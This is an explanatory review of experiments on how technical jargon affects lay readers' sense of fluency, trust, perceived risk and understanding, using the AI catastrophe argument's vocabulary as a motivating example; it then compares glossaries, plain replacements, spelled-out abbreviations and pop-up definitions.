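# Experimental evidence on how jargon affects lay readers' trust and engagement with arguments about risk

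## What counts as jargon, and what do experiments on it measure?

Jargon is vocabulary that belongs to a field or group and that people outside it rarely use or understand. Writing guides have long told experts to avoid it when addressing lay readers, meaning readers without training in the subject. Since the late 2010s, psychologists and communication researchers have tested that advice by comparing people's responses to the same message with and without technical terms. The results are more mixed than the usual summary, which is that jargon repels readers even when the writer defines it. Technical terms can also make a writer seem expert and a thin explanation more satisfying.

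These questions matter most to people who want to convince strangers of an alarming claim, such as the AI catastrophe argument, which holds that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Much of that argument's wording comes from the rationalists, a loose, mostly online community around LessWrong, a forum that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The rationalists set out to reason better, mainly by using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many came to think that a machine far more capable than people would be very hard to control. They worked out much of the case for that fear among themselves, years before most AI companies discussed it in public, and coined or borrowed shorthand such as "instrumental convergence", "foom" and "p(doom)". Writers who later took up the argument often kept the shorthand.

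### Three kinds of jargon

Merriam-Webster defines jargon as "the technical terminology or characteristic idiom of a special activity or group", which covers a forum's slang as well as a chemist's technical terms but does not help much with counting. Coleman and Lin (2026), in *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon*, looked for an agreed rule to separate medical jargon from ordinary words and found none. They counted every term with a specific meaning in health care, including "doctor" and "lung", and found that nine trainee doctors used 7.2 unexplained jargon terms per hundred words in messages to patients. A stricter rule would have given a lower figure.

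Three kinds of jargon fail to communicate in different ways. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, tested all three on 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair.

Unfamiliar words are the standard example of jargon. When asked what a doctor means by "febrile", 9% of the fairgoers knew that it means feverish. The rest at least had a chance to notice that they didn't know the word.

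An acronym can be hard to understand even when the words it stands for are easy. Only 11% of participants could explain an instruction to be "NPO" at a given hour, while 75% could explain "nothing by mouth", which is what the Latin abbreviation means. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the same people explained both in their own words.

Everyday words used in a special sense are especially likely to mislead. Four of 215 people knew that an "occult infection" is a hidden infection, and more thought it had something to do with a curse. Only about a fifth realised that an "impressive" X-ray is generally bad news. But 96% knew that a "negative" cancer screening was good news, and Gotlieb and colleagues suspect people learned that sense of the word from virus testing during the pandemic. The questions about "impressive" and "negative" offered options such as good news and bad news,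 so guessing could raise those scores in a way it could not for "occult". Since 65% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, the general public would probably do somewhat worse.

A reader who meets an everyday word used in a technical sense gets no sign that they are missing anything. WAMC's philosophical commentary *The dangers of hidden jargon in communicating science* (2017) adds that experts sometimes don't notice either, because the technical sense has become what the word means to them. The commentary gives examples but no data, but the mechanism is plausible and would explain why this kind of jargon survives careful editing.

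### How researchers find it

Asking experts which of their words are obscure works badly, since people who know a term overestimate how many others know it. Most researchers count instead. Sharon and Baram-Tsabari (2014), in *Measuring Mumbo-Jumbo*, compared how often a word occurs in about 17 million words of journal articles with how often it occurs in about 97 million words of general British English. They first set aside the 9,000 most common word families, then scored what was left:

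jargonness = log₁₀ (frequency in scientific text ÷ frequency in general text)

"Solubilities" is 213 times as common in the journals as in general English, so it scores 2.33. A word that never occurs in the general collection scores 3. Scoring words this way makes it possible to measure the number of technical terms separately from their obscurity, whereas "less jargon" could mean a reduction in either. When two physicists announced the discovery of a Higgs-like particle in 2012, they used far fewer technical terms at the press conference than in their seminars for colleagues, but the terms they did use were more obscure (a median score of 1.65, against 1.33 in the seminars). The transcripts covered only about ten minutes of each event, so the example illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about physicists in general.

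*Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* (Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues, 2017) describes the De-Jargonizer, a website for scientists that classifies words by how often they occur in a single collection of over 90 million words from the BBC's sites between 2012 and 2015. Words that occur more than 1,000 times count as common, those that occur fewer than 50 times count as jargon, and the rest are mid-frequency. A text starts at 100 points and loses half a point for each percent of mid-frequency words and a full point for each percent of jargon, so a hundred-word notice with ten mid-frequency words and five jargon words scores 90.

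The usual benchmark for jargon counts comes from reading research, which suggests that readers need to know about 98% of the words in a text to understand it properly (some estimates go as low as 95%). Rakedzon and colleagues used the program to analyze 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two biology journals. Jargon made up 8% of the words in one journal's summaries and 12% in the other's, even though both journals ask authors to avoid complex terminology there.

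Both methods have a serious limit: they look at one word at a time. The De-Jargonizer marked "fatigue" as moderately familiar in a text where it meant the weakening of metal. Sharon and Baram-Tsabari's method cannot distinguish a carbon sink from a kitchen sink, and it treats "the big bang" as three ordinary words. Frequency counts therefore do well on unfamiliar words but tend to miss everyday words with a special sense. They will underestimate how hard a vocabulary is for newcomers if a group has built it largely from ordinary English, as the rationalists have built part of theirs.

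The other gap is that researchers have mostly identified jargon from the expert's perspective rather than the reader's, as *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* notes. Experiments can easily fill this gap by asking readers. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo asked participants to rate how "jargony" each text was from 1 to 7, to confirm that they saw the version with more jargon as more jargony.

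### The standard experiment

In most of the experiments, researchers write a short text in plain words and a second version with technical terms. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one version, so that on average the two groups differ only in the wording they saw. Participants then rate statements or questions on seven-point scales, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers compare the groups' averages. A gap of 0.3 points is equivalent to three in ten readers moving up one point and the rest staying where they were.

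Some researchers instead show every participant both kinds of wording, on different topics. This takes fewer people because each reader serves as their own comparison, but it also makes readers more likely to notice the contrast. To avoid drawing attention to the jargon, Cruz and Lombrozo ran one of their studies with separate groups and dropped the question about it.

The choice that matters most is how the technical terms get into the text. Take an invented warning:

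- Plain: "The dam is weakening because water is washing soil out from under it."
- Replaced jargon: "The dam is weakening because of backward erosion piping."
- Added jargon: "The dam is weakening because water is washing soil out from under it (backward erosion piping)."

When jargon replaces a plain explanation, lay readers get a hard phrase and lose the explanation. If they then doubt the warning, researchers can't tell whether the doubt comes from the strange words or the missing reason unless they supply the meaning some other way, such as in a pop-up definition. When jargon is added to the explanation, readers lose nothing, but the text is longer and the phrase in brackets may look like a credential. Cruz and Lombrozo tested both forms against the same plain text. In their shortest explanations, the plain and replaced versions ran to 10–15 words and the added versions to 20–22. Two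 experiments on "the effect of jargon" can easily get different results because one replaced the explanation with jargon and the other added jargon to it.

### What the ratings capture

Processing fluency is how easy readers say a text feels to read. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment in the field, which had 650 participants and measured fluency with statements such as "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me." Such statements don't measure how fast people read or whether they understood the point.

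People often confuse perceived understanding, which is how well readers think they followed a text, with tested understanding, which is how well they answer questions about it, as the fairgoers in Minnesota had to. The two are somewhat related, since Gotlieb and colleagues' respondents were right more often when they were more confident. But Coleman and Lin cite research in which patients misunderstood terms they had said were familiar, and confidence is probably especially misleading for everyday words that have a specialized meaning. Many jargon experiments don't test understanding. Bullock and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not measure comprehension.

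Credibility is also distinct from trust. Zimmermann and Jucks (2018), in *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon*, use credibility for the reliability of the information and trustworthiness for the reliability of the person who gives it. Trust in an expert divides into judgements of expertise (whether the person knows the subject), integrity (whether they are honest and careful) and benevolence (whether they mean well). Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, turned these into a questionnaire of 14 pairs of opposites, such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest. They then asked 137 people to rate six fictitious authors of the same blog entry on neurology. A student three semesters into a medical degree scored 3.80 out of 7 for expertise and 4.45 for benevolence. A research neurologist, accused of releasing a drug for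 profit before studying its side effects properly, scored 4.74 for expertise, 2.41 for integrity and 1.88 for benevolence. Readers clearly distinguish competence from character, but they distinguish honesty from good will much less, at least in descriptions as blunt as these. In a sample of 345 students, integrity and benevolence scores correlated at 0.71.

Researchers also measure engagement, usually meaning interest in the subject and a wish to have more to do with it. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* relies on readers' reports of how interested they are, how well they think they understand, and how far they identify with the science community. Such reports do not show whether anyone went on to read another article. Resistance to persuasion, finally, is a reader's urge to argue against a message or to resent it as pressure.

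These scales overlap more than their labels suggest. One statement on Bullock and colleagues' resistance scale reads "The scientific messages were not very credible", so a reader who merely found the text unconvincing scores higher on resistance. Some studies treat perceived understanding as a separate outcome, while others treat it as a sign of engagement.

We can therefore infer little about one measure from a result on another. Someone can find the dam notice hard to read, conclude that a real engineer wrote it, suspect the engineer of hiding something, and still move out of the valley. Zimmermann and Jucks found that heavy use of medical terms led readers to see an expert as more competent but as having less integrity and benevolence. Cruz and Lombrozo found cases where readers judged an explanation with jargon more satisfying but less comprehensible. The outcomes that matter most for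 a warning are whether people believe it and what they do about it, but the experiments measure those less often than how the text felt to readers.

### Indirect and total effects

Most of these studies connect the feeling to the belief with a statistical method called mediation analysis. It splits the effect of jargon into a part that passes through a measured intermediate step, here fluency, and a part that does not. If jargon changes fluency by *a* points, and each extra point of fluency changes belief by *b* points, then the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. Whatever jargon does to belief by any other route is the direct effect, and

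total effect = (*a* × *b*) + direct effect

Suppose half of a group reads the dam warning with jargon, half reads it in plain words, and everyone rates from 1 to 7 how far they believe the dam is dangerous. Jargon lowers fluency by 0.8 points, so *a* = −0.8. Each additional point of fluency goes with 0.5 points more belief, so *b* = 0.5. The indirect effect is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. But the jargon also leads some readers to think an engineer wrote the notice, which adds 0.4 points of belief. The total effect is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, and both groups believe the warning equally. If thinking an engineer wrote it added 0.7 points instead, the total effect would be +0.3 and the jargon group would believe the warning more, though the indirect effect would still be −0.4.

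In either case, a researcher could truthfully report that jargon reduced belief through fluency. But an official who removed the technical terms after reading only that sentence would not increase belief in the first case and would reduce it in the second. The official should choose which notice to print based on the total effect, since the indirect effect is evidence about a mechanism.

Because readers are randomly assigned to a wording, *a* is a real effect of that wording on how easy the text feels. Readers are not randomly assigned to find a text easy, so *b*, the link between ease and the outcome, is only a correlation. A reader who knows about dams will find the notice easier and may also take a leak more seriously, in which case *b* will include some of the effect of that knowledge. Bullock and colleagues concede that, because they measured everything in one sitting, they cannot be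 sure that the links between their measures are causal. They coded the plain version as 1, so a positive *a* in their results means that plain wording felt easier.

Some studies link two intermediate steps in a chain, and the indirect effect is the product of the effects along it. Suppose jargon lowers fluency by 0.8 points, each point of fluency lowers resistance by 0.3, and each point of resistance lowers belief by 0.4. The indirect effect is −0.8 × −0.3 × −0.4, or about −0.1, which is a tenth of one step on a seven-point scale. With several hundred readers, an effect that small can still be statistically significant.

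## Does jargon put readers off even when the terms are defined?

The claim that defining jargon does not help comes mainly from one experiment at Ohio State University. It is good evidence that jargon makes a short text feel harder to read, and that offering definitions doesn't make it feel easier. It is much weaker evidence that jargon turned readers against the subject of the text, and it did not test definitions that readers couldn't avoid.

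Hillary Shulman, Graham Dixon, Olivia Bullock and Daniel Colón Amill ran the experiment and divided the results between two papers. Bullock and colleagues reported readers' views of the technologies they had read about, and *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports the same readers' views of themselves. The second paper therefore adds outcomes to the first but is not an independent check on it.

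### The Ohio State experiment

The participants were 650 US adults aged 18 to 80 from an online panel, and 62% were women. (The group sizes in the first paper add up to 640, so the analysis seems to have left out ten people.) Each person read three paragraphs, one on self-driving cars, one on surgical robots and one on bioprinting (printing living tissue). Each paragraph had one sentence introducing the technology, one explaining how it works and one describing its possible risks.

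About half the participants read paragraphs that each contained ten technical terms. The rest read versions of the same length with short plain explanations in place of the terms, so this comparison tested the effect of replacing jargon. Each participant read the same kind of wording for all three topics. In an example from Ohio State University's press release, *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), the jargon version attributed the robot's performance to "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", and the plain version attributed it to "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky".

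The researchers also gave half the participants pop-ups. Readers of the jargon version could hold the pointer over an underlined term to see the wording from the plain version. According to Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* (2020), the pop-ups in the plain version translated the simple words into jargon.

After each paragraph, participants rated how easy it was to read and how risky the technology seemed. At the end they rated their resistance to the messages and their support for adopting the technologies. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

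Jargon made the paragraphs feel harder to read. Average fluency was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it, and wording accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings (an eta squared of .11). If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the plain version would have given the higher rating roughly seven times in ten. This is a large effect for a few sentences of text. Still, 4.57 is above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical reader found the jargon version somewhat easy to read.

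The pop-up definitions made no detectable difference to fluency (p = .54), and jargon lowered fluency about as much with them as without them (p = .68 for the interaction). The sample was large enough that any benefit to readers of the jargon version was probably no more than about 0.3 points of the 0.7-point gap.

For the other outcomes, Bullock and colleagues reported only indirect effects. The table gives these as effects of jargon, measured against the standard deviation (the typical distance of a rating from the average).

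| Outcome | Kind of effect | Effect of jargon, in points | 95% interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Difference between the groups | −0.70 | −0.86 to −0.54 | 0.65 |
| Resistance to persuasion | Indirect, through fluency | +0.21 | 0.15 to 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Perceived risk | Indirect, through fluency and then resistance | +0.11 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Support for the technologies | Indirect, through fluency and then resistance | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.06 | 0.07 |

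The figure for risk is the product of three estimates. In that analysis, plain wording raised fluency by 0.73 points, each point of fluency went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk. Multiplying these (0.73 × −0.30 × 0.51) gives −0.11 for plain wording, or +0.11 for jargon.

The second paper's outcomes are about the reader. Its abstract describes a similar chain, in which jargon affects how far people identify with the science community, and this in turn affects their interest in science and how well they think they understand it. According to Ohio State University's press release, people who had read jargon were less interested in science, thought themselves worse at it, and felt less informed and less qualified to discuss it. The release gives no figures for these differences. Psychologists often treat interest in science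 as a fairly stable trait, and Shulman took the results to show that it can shift, "at least in the short-term". Participants answered minutes after reading and were not surveyed again later, so the study doesn't show whether the shift lasted.

### How effort could turn into doubt

The researchers explain their result with feelings-as-information theory, rather than by readers failing to understand the words. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz helped develop the theory to explain how moods affect judgements. Schwarz et al. (2021) review several decades of experiments that apply it to the feeling that thinking is easy or difficult. Easy reading is mildly pleasant and difficult reading mildly unpleasant, and people notice the feeling more readily than its cause. When they then make a judgement, they treat the feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging.

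In one demonstration, people who read a recipe or exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected the activity to take longer and be more complicated, and were less willing to try it. They had mistaken the effort of reading for a sign that the activity was hard. In other experiments, the effect of a bad font disappeared once people realised that the font was making the text hard to read.

What readers conclude from struggling through a paragraph depends on the question they are asked. Readers asked whether a technology is dangerous may reason that unfamiliar things are risky, while readers asked whether they are good at science may reason that the paragraph was hard because they are not. In its discussion of self-perception, *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* compares this to an exam, where people judge how well they know the subject by how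 easy they found the test. Together, the two Ohio State papers test both conclusions.

A bad font has nothing to do with whether surgical robots are safe, so it shouldn't affect readers' judgement. Jargon is less clear-cut, because someone who finds "motion scaling" hard to read probably does know little about surgical robots. They may be right to feel less informed after reading the term, and the plain version may have left its readers overconfident. But it would be a mistake for readers to conclude from their lack of knowledge that the field isn't for them or that the machine is unsafe.

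Under the theory, readers can also react quite differently to the same effort. Schwarz et al. cite work in which researchers led people to see hard-to-pronounce product names as a sign of advanced technology, and the usual disadvantage of such names weakened. Readers may also blame the writer for the difficulty, which should protect their view of the subject but would hardly help their view of the writer. And people rely less on feelings of ease or difficulty when a topic matters to them personally. Paid survey-takers reading about bioprinting are therefore probably close to the ideal population for finding an effect of fluency, unlike patients reading about their own operations.

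The step from difficulty to perceived risk is a weak point in Bullock and colleagues' argument. They based it partly on Song and Schwarz's *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky* (2009), in which people rated invented food additives as more harmful when the names were hard to say. Bahník and Vranka's *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017) did not reproduce the link with newly made names, except when the hard names were also longer. Schwarz et al. reply that some of the new names were real medicines with a typo, which may have looked familiar even though they were hard to pronounce. That is a fair objection to those names, but an effect that appears with one list of words and not another may not appear with "vigilance decrement", one of the terms in the Ohio State paragraphs.

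### Offering a definition is not the same as giving one

In the Ohio State University study, the definitions were in pop-ups that readers saw only if they held the mouse over a jargon term, although the university announced that it made no difference whether the terms "were defined in the text". Shulman said in an interview for *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (Social Science Space, 2020) that participants who could have had the terms defined "chose not to". If so, the people in the definitions group mostly read the same text as the people without definitions, which would explain why they found it equally hard.

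Shulman drew a different conclusion from the unopened definitions. She reasoned that if jargon did harm because people misunderstood it, they would have wanted the definitions, so the harm must come from feeling that the message is not for them. "You can tell them what the terms mean, but it doesn't matter," she told the university's press office.

There are more mundane explanations. Participants were working through a survey of about 20 minutes, faced no quiz on the content and had no use for the information afterwards. The survey required them to keep each paragraph on screen for at least four seconds, which is too little time to read three sentences. Anyone answering on a phone would have had no mouse pointer to hold over a word. Participants may have skipped a definition because they misunderstood the term and didn't care, or because they thought they had the gist. Their average fluency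 rating, slightly on the easy side, fits the second possibility quite well.

Shulman may still be right that jargon discourages people from looking things up, which would matter a great deal to anyone who writes for the public. But in that case, the experiment supports the claim that optional definitions, such as pop-ups, fail because readers ignore them. It offers almost no evidence on whether definitions fail when people read them. Testing that would require putting definitions in the sentences themselves or in a glossary that readers see first.

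The experiment cannot separate the effect of effort from the effect of not understanding. Bullock and colleagues meant the pop-up definitions to hold comprehension constant, so that any remaining difference would be due to the experience of reading. This works only if people used them. The experiment did not test comprehension, so the jargon readers may have given lower ratings because they didn't know what the robot did.

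The two versions also differed slightly in content. The jargon version of the surgical-robot sentence said the system uses AI, while the plain version mentioned only "programming", so anyone uneasy about AI had an extra reason to see risk in the jargon version. According to Physics Today, the jargon version of the bioprinting paragraph called the technique "one of the most exciting innovations in MedTech", while the plain version called it "an exciting innovation". Readers who dislike hype might have resisted the jargon version a little more. Neither difference probably explains a 0.7-point gap in how easy the text felt, but the effects on risk and support are small enough that such details could matter.

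The definitions condition significantly predicted support for the technologies (B = .22, p < .05) after accounting for wording, fluency and resistance. The coefficient is nearly three times the size of jargon's reported indirect effect on support. Presumably people with pop-ups were more supportive, but Bullock and colleagues don't state which group they coded as 1, so the effect could run the other way. The effect also can't be put down purely to explaining jargon, because half the pop-up group read the plain version and saw the jargon only in the pop-ups. The result may well be chance, since it is one significant coefficient among several non-significant ones, but it is some evidence against the claim that definitions don't matter.

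### Did jargon change what readers thought of the technology?

Bullock and colleagues do not report whether people who read jargon ended up more resistant, more worried or less supportive than people who read plain words. They give group averages only for fluency. For the other three outcomes, they give indirect effects but neither total effects nor the averages needed to calculate them.

In the case of risk, the statistical model they used allows jargon to act by four routes:

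total effect on risk = (jargon → fluency → resistance → risk) + (jargon → fluency → risk) + (jargon → resistance → risk) + direct effect

The reported 0.11 is the first of these terms. The second may well add to it, since a text that feels hard to read could make a technology seem riskier even if readers don't argue with the message. The others could be positive or negative. For example, if jargon made the writer seem more competent, that could lower perceived risk in a way the researchers did not measure. The total could therefore be larger than 0.11, zero, or slightly negative.

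A direct comparison of the two groups would have been the study's strongest evidence, because random assignment would justify a causal interpretation without further assumptions. The indirect effects are based on correlations between ratings, so they may partly reflect other differences between readers, such as how closely they follow technology news.

The order of the questions may also have affected the results. Schwarz et al. advise researchers to ask about fluency last, because a question about difficulty can alert people to its source and so remove its influence. The Ohio State participants answered fifteen questions about ease before the questions about resistance and support. If the theory the researchers were testing is right, this order should have weakened the effects, and the true effects may be larger. However, people who have just reported three times that the terms felt unfamiliar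 may try to be consistent when they rate their own grasp of science.

Even taken at face value, the effects on risk and support are small. The 0.11-point shift in risk is equivalent to one reader in nine moving one step on the scale, and the shift in support to about one in twelve. Bullock and colleagues describe both effects as large because their models explained 20% of the variation in risk and 21% in support. But those percentages are for the whole model, and much of the explained variation probably arises because people who resisted the messages also disliked the technologies, whichever version they had read. A gap of 0.11 between two equally sized groups accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in risk ratings.

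The effect on resistance is larger, at 0.21 points, though the scale partly measures whether people found the text credible. None of this reached the wider public. Ohio State University said in its press release that reading jargon "led people to not believe the science", which is a claim about a total effect. For interest in science, the release describes a plain difference between the groups, so the second paper's claim is better supported, at least in the form of its evidence. Without a figure for the difference, it is hard to tell whether it is large enough to matter.

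### How far the effect extends

In a 2024 experiment, Shulman and Blue Lerner got different results from her group's earlier studies. In 2020 Shulman had said that the group had studied about 20 political and scientific topics, "all with the same results". The 2024 experiment tested words about scientific method, such as "causality", "random assignment" and "ecological validity" (how well a study's conditions match real life). Shulman and Lerner gave 209 people a short article about a trial of a lung cancer drug, with or without such terms.

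The terms had no clear effect on how easy the article felt. Readers of the jargon version rated it roughly 0.1 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .42). The sample was small, but an effect as large as the 0.7 points in the earlier experiment would almost certainly have shown up. One likely reason is that people learn many of these words at school. Another is that some of the words have no plain equivalent, so the researchers had to pad the plain version with filler, which may have made the two versions more alike than usual.

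Lerner and Shulman then looked at political ideology, without predicting what they would find. The method terms lowered fluency by 0.56 points among liberals and raised it by 0.27 among conservatives, each with a standard error of 0.26. Researchers usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is about twice its standard error, so the result for liberals just passes and the result for conservatives falls well short. The difference between the two groups also barely passes (t = 2.00). Ohio State University's *Shulman, Lerner research shows difference in how liberals and conservatives react* (2024) nevertheless reported that conservatives "react more positively to scientific jargon".

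With the plain version of the article, each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale went with a fluency rating 0.15 points lower. With the jargon version, ideology made almost no difference. So liberals seem to have found the plain version easier than conservatives did, while both groups seem to have found the jargon version about equally easy. Lerner and Shulman speculate that conservatives' enthusiasm for doing their own research made them overconfident about the jargon, but that would not explain why they found the plain version harder than liberals did. The study used one article and about 200 readers, so the whole pattern could easily fail to appear in a second study.

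In *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, Dayton and Dragojevic (2024) had Americans listen to someone describing science with or without jargon, in either a standard American or a Hispanic accent. Jargon made both speakers harder to follow, especially the one with the Hispanic accent. But it reduced the credibility of the speaker and the message, and listeners' intention to look for more information, only when the speaker had the Hispanic accent.

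For the American-accented speaker, jargon reduced fluency but did not detectably worsen the other outcomes. An indirect effect reported on its own can hide this pattern, so the unreported total effects in the Ohio State experiment may not match the reported paths. Why the accent mattered is less clear. Difficulty may add up, so that jargon does harm only when the listener is already working hard. It would then do the most harm in demanding settings, such as a long text or a noisy room. Or listeners may be readier to hold difficulty against a speaker they see as foreign, in which case the harm would depend on who is speaking.

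Outside science, people's responses to difficult language vary even more. University of Florida's *Workplace Jargon Hurts Employee Morale, Collaboration, Study Finds* describes an experiment, co-authored by Bullock, in which older workers had more trouble with office jargon than younger ones but were more likely to intend to ask what it meant. Younger workers who were confused tended not to ask. The older workers' response suggests that people don't always take difficulty as a sign that a message isn't meant for them.

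Bullock has since tested legal language on more than 1,000 people who imagined serving on a jury. Half read testimony with the original legal terms, and half read a translation in which, for example, "defalcations" became "misused funds". The University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) reports that the jargon lowered fluency, which led to more guilty verdicts and less confidence in the decision and in the courts. This may therefore be another indirect effect. The university gives no verdict counts.

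If the jury finding holds up, it is a more serious outcome than a rating of interest, but it also shows how little feelings-as-information theory predicts in advance. The Ohio State readers supposedly reacted to their discomfort by arguing with the message. Jurors who argued with the testimony could just as easily have found the case unproven and acquitted. The theory fits either verdict, because jurors could blame their discomfort on the evidence or on the defendant.

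The clearest exception is Hansford and Coe (2019), *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, a survey experiment on two US Supreme Court decisions that varied difficult language and technical terms separately. Complex language could make people less likely to accept the less polarizing of the two rulings, as the research on fluency would predict, but legalistic terminology made people more likely to accept a ruling. The Ohio State experiments could not separate these effects, because the technical terms in their paragraphs were also what made the text difficult. Court rulings are a special case, since people may expect legal language from a judge and think less of a ruling without it. But readers have expectations about scientists and engineers too, and a term that takes some effort to understand may also reassure them that the author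 knows the subject.

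## Do glossaries, plain replacements or pictures help readers understand?

Replacing technical terms with plain words helps lay readers understand a text, but it usually raises their comprehension scores by only a few percentage points. Definitions help less consistently. The Ohio State readers apparently didn't open the definitions they were offered, but other teams have tested explanations that readers could hardly miss or had good reason to use. Most of these teams tested what readers understood, either alone or along with how the text felt to them.

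### A glossary against plain words

Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021) ran the largest direct comparison in *How to Put It Plainly?*, which aimed to work out how psychologists should summarise research for the public. The study had 2,288 German-speaking participants, about 1,100 of whom were in the part that varied the technical terms. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers from each level of German secondary schooling and excluded anyone with a psychology degree, so the sample was less educated than the fairgoers in Minnesota.

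Each participant read two summaries of research on resilience, the ability to cope with adversity, and spent at least three minutes on each. One group read technical terms with no explanation, and another read the same text with a glossary at the end. A third group read everyday descriptions in place of the terms. For example, "feeling safe in relationships" could replace "secure attachment".

They then rated, from 1 to 8, how much they agreed that the language was easy to read (perceived accessibility), that the information was understandable (perceived understanding) and that they could now join a discussion of the topic (which the researchers call empowerment). On the next page they answered a four-option question about the summary's main message.

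| Outcome | Terms unexplained | Glossary at the end | Terms replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accessibility | 4.69 | 5.13 | 5.22 |
| Perceived understanding | 4.62 | 5.36 | 5.29 |
| Empowerment | 3.65 | 4.30 | 4.32 |
| Correct answers about the main message | 63.6% | 62.0% | 68.8% |

Readers rated summaries with a glossary about as highly as summaries with plain replacements, and both clearly higher than summaries with unexplained terms. The gains of 0.4 to 0.7 points are modest, between a fifth and somewhat over a third of a standard deviation. The Ohio State gap was larger, but those paragraphs were dense with jargon.

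Readers with a glossary were the most likely to call the text understandable but got the fewest test answers right. They scored 1.6 points lower than readers with unexplained terms. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample was large enough to make a true benefit from the glossary of more than about four points unlikely. Readers given plain replacements scored 6.8 points higher than those with a glossary (p = .012) and 5.2 points higher than those with unexplained terms. The second difference is less certain, since its p-value of .051 is just above the usual threshold of .05. Kerwer and colleagues still count their prediction of that difference as confirmed, presumably because they had specified its direction in advance and so could use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value.

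Kerwer and colleagues suggest that a glossary at the end makes readers jump between the text and the list and hold both in mind, which leaves less attention for the message. Psychologists call this the split-attention effect. But the test asked only about the main message, so readers may have learned the terms without this showing in their scores. Or a glossary may simply reassure people who never consult it. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

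A second study by the same team, with 2,211 people who had some interest in psychology, found less favorable results for glossaries. The glossary explained statistics, such as what a correlation of 0.40 means. Every version without it had a short verbal interpretation in the text, such as "This is a medium-sized relationship." For the simpler summaries, versions with the glossary scored about 5.5 to 5.7 for accessibility, and versions without it scored 6.1 to 6.3. For the more complex summaries, readers who got the number, a verbal interpretation and the glossary answered 62% of questions correctly, against about 69% in every other group. So readers seem to like a glossary when they would otherwise get no explanation, but to find it a burden when the text could have explained the meaning directly.

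The subject matter affected understanding more than either. One of the two resilience summaries reported a more complicated analysis, and readers' odds of answering correctly about it were less than a third of their odds for the other. Replacing the terms multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.4.

A bigger trial of plain rewriting found a gain of similar size. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers used a language model to simplify 31 texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, aiming to lose as little content as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals or the simplified versions. Those who read simplified texts scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions and rated the texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. The model could change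 whole sentences as well as vocabulary, so replacing the jargon alone would probably have helped readers less.

Writers also find it hard to replace every technical term. Breuer, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *A very first clue on the subject*, held focus groups with 26 people, 15 of them laypeople interested in psychology. Participants read summaries by members of Kerwer's team, who had followed their own rule of replacing technical terms. Readers still had trouble with words such as "perception" and "attention", which psychologists use in a narrower sense than other people do, and asked for glossaries, text boxes, pop-ups or explanations in brackets.

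### Writing out abbreviations

The simplest change, writing abbreviations out in full, produced the biggest gains in tested understanding. In *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022) gave 60 heart-failure patients at three US hospitals a clinical text containing ten common terms. The half who read the terms written out understood 95% of them, compared with 62% for the half who read them as abbreviations.

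The average hides very different results for individual terms:

| Abbreviation | Understood | Written out | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 93% | medical doctor | 100% |
| pt | 67% | patient | 100% |
| hx | 43% | history | 100% |
| HTN | 23% | hypertension | 97% |
| HF | 20% | heart failure | 100% |
| MI | 37% | myocardial infarction | 53% |

All of these patients had heart failure, yet only six of the 30 who saw "HF" understood it. Everyone who saw the full words did. Writing out "MI" helped much less, because "myocardial infarction" is itself a technical term for a heart attack. (The 16-point difference was not statistically significant, though with 30 people per group the trial could have missed a real effect.)

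Three abbreviations, "HF", "HTN" and "hx", account for more than 60% of the total gain, so the overall figure depends heavily on which ten terms the researchers picked. A list of abbreviations like "MD" would have shown almost no benefit. As with "NPO" in the Minnesota study, writing out an abbreviation works when the reader already knows the words it stands for, and most of these patients already knew what heart failure was.

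### Pop-up definitions that worked

NoteAid is a program that finds medical terms in a patient's records and attaches a plain definition to each. Its pop-ups work much like the ones in the Ohio State experiment.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of NoteAid in a Community Hospital Setting*, Lalor, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested NoteAid's pop-up definitions on 174 people in a hospital waiting room in Lowell, Massachusetts, most of them patients with diabetes. Participants read 14 short passages from real medical notes and chose which of three sentences was closest in meaning to a highlighted part. Those without definitions got 65% right and those with pop-ups got 73%, a difference of about one question in 14. Among 200 online participants, the scores were 76% and 83%. The online result is weaker evidence because the team recruited the pop-up group only after collecting all the answers without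 definitions, but the gains were nearly identical.

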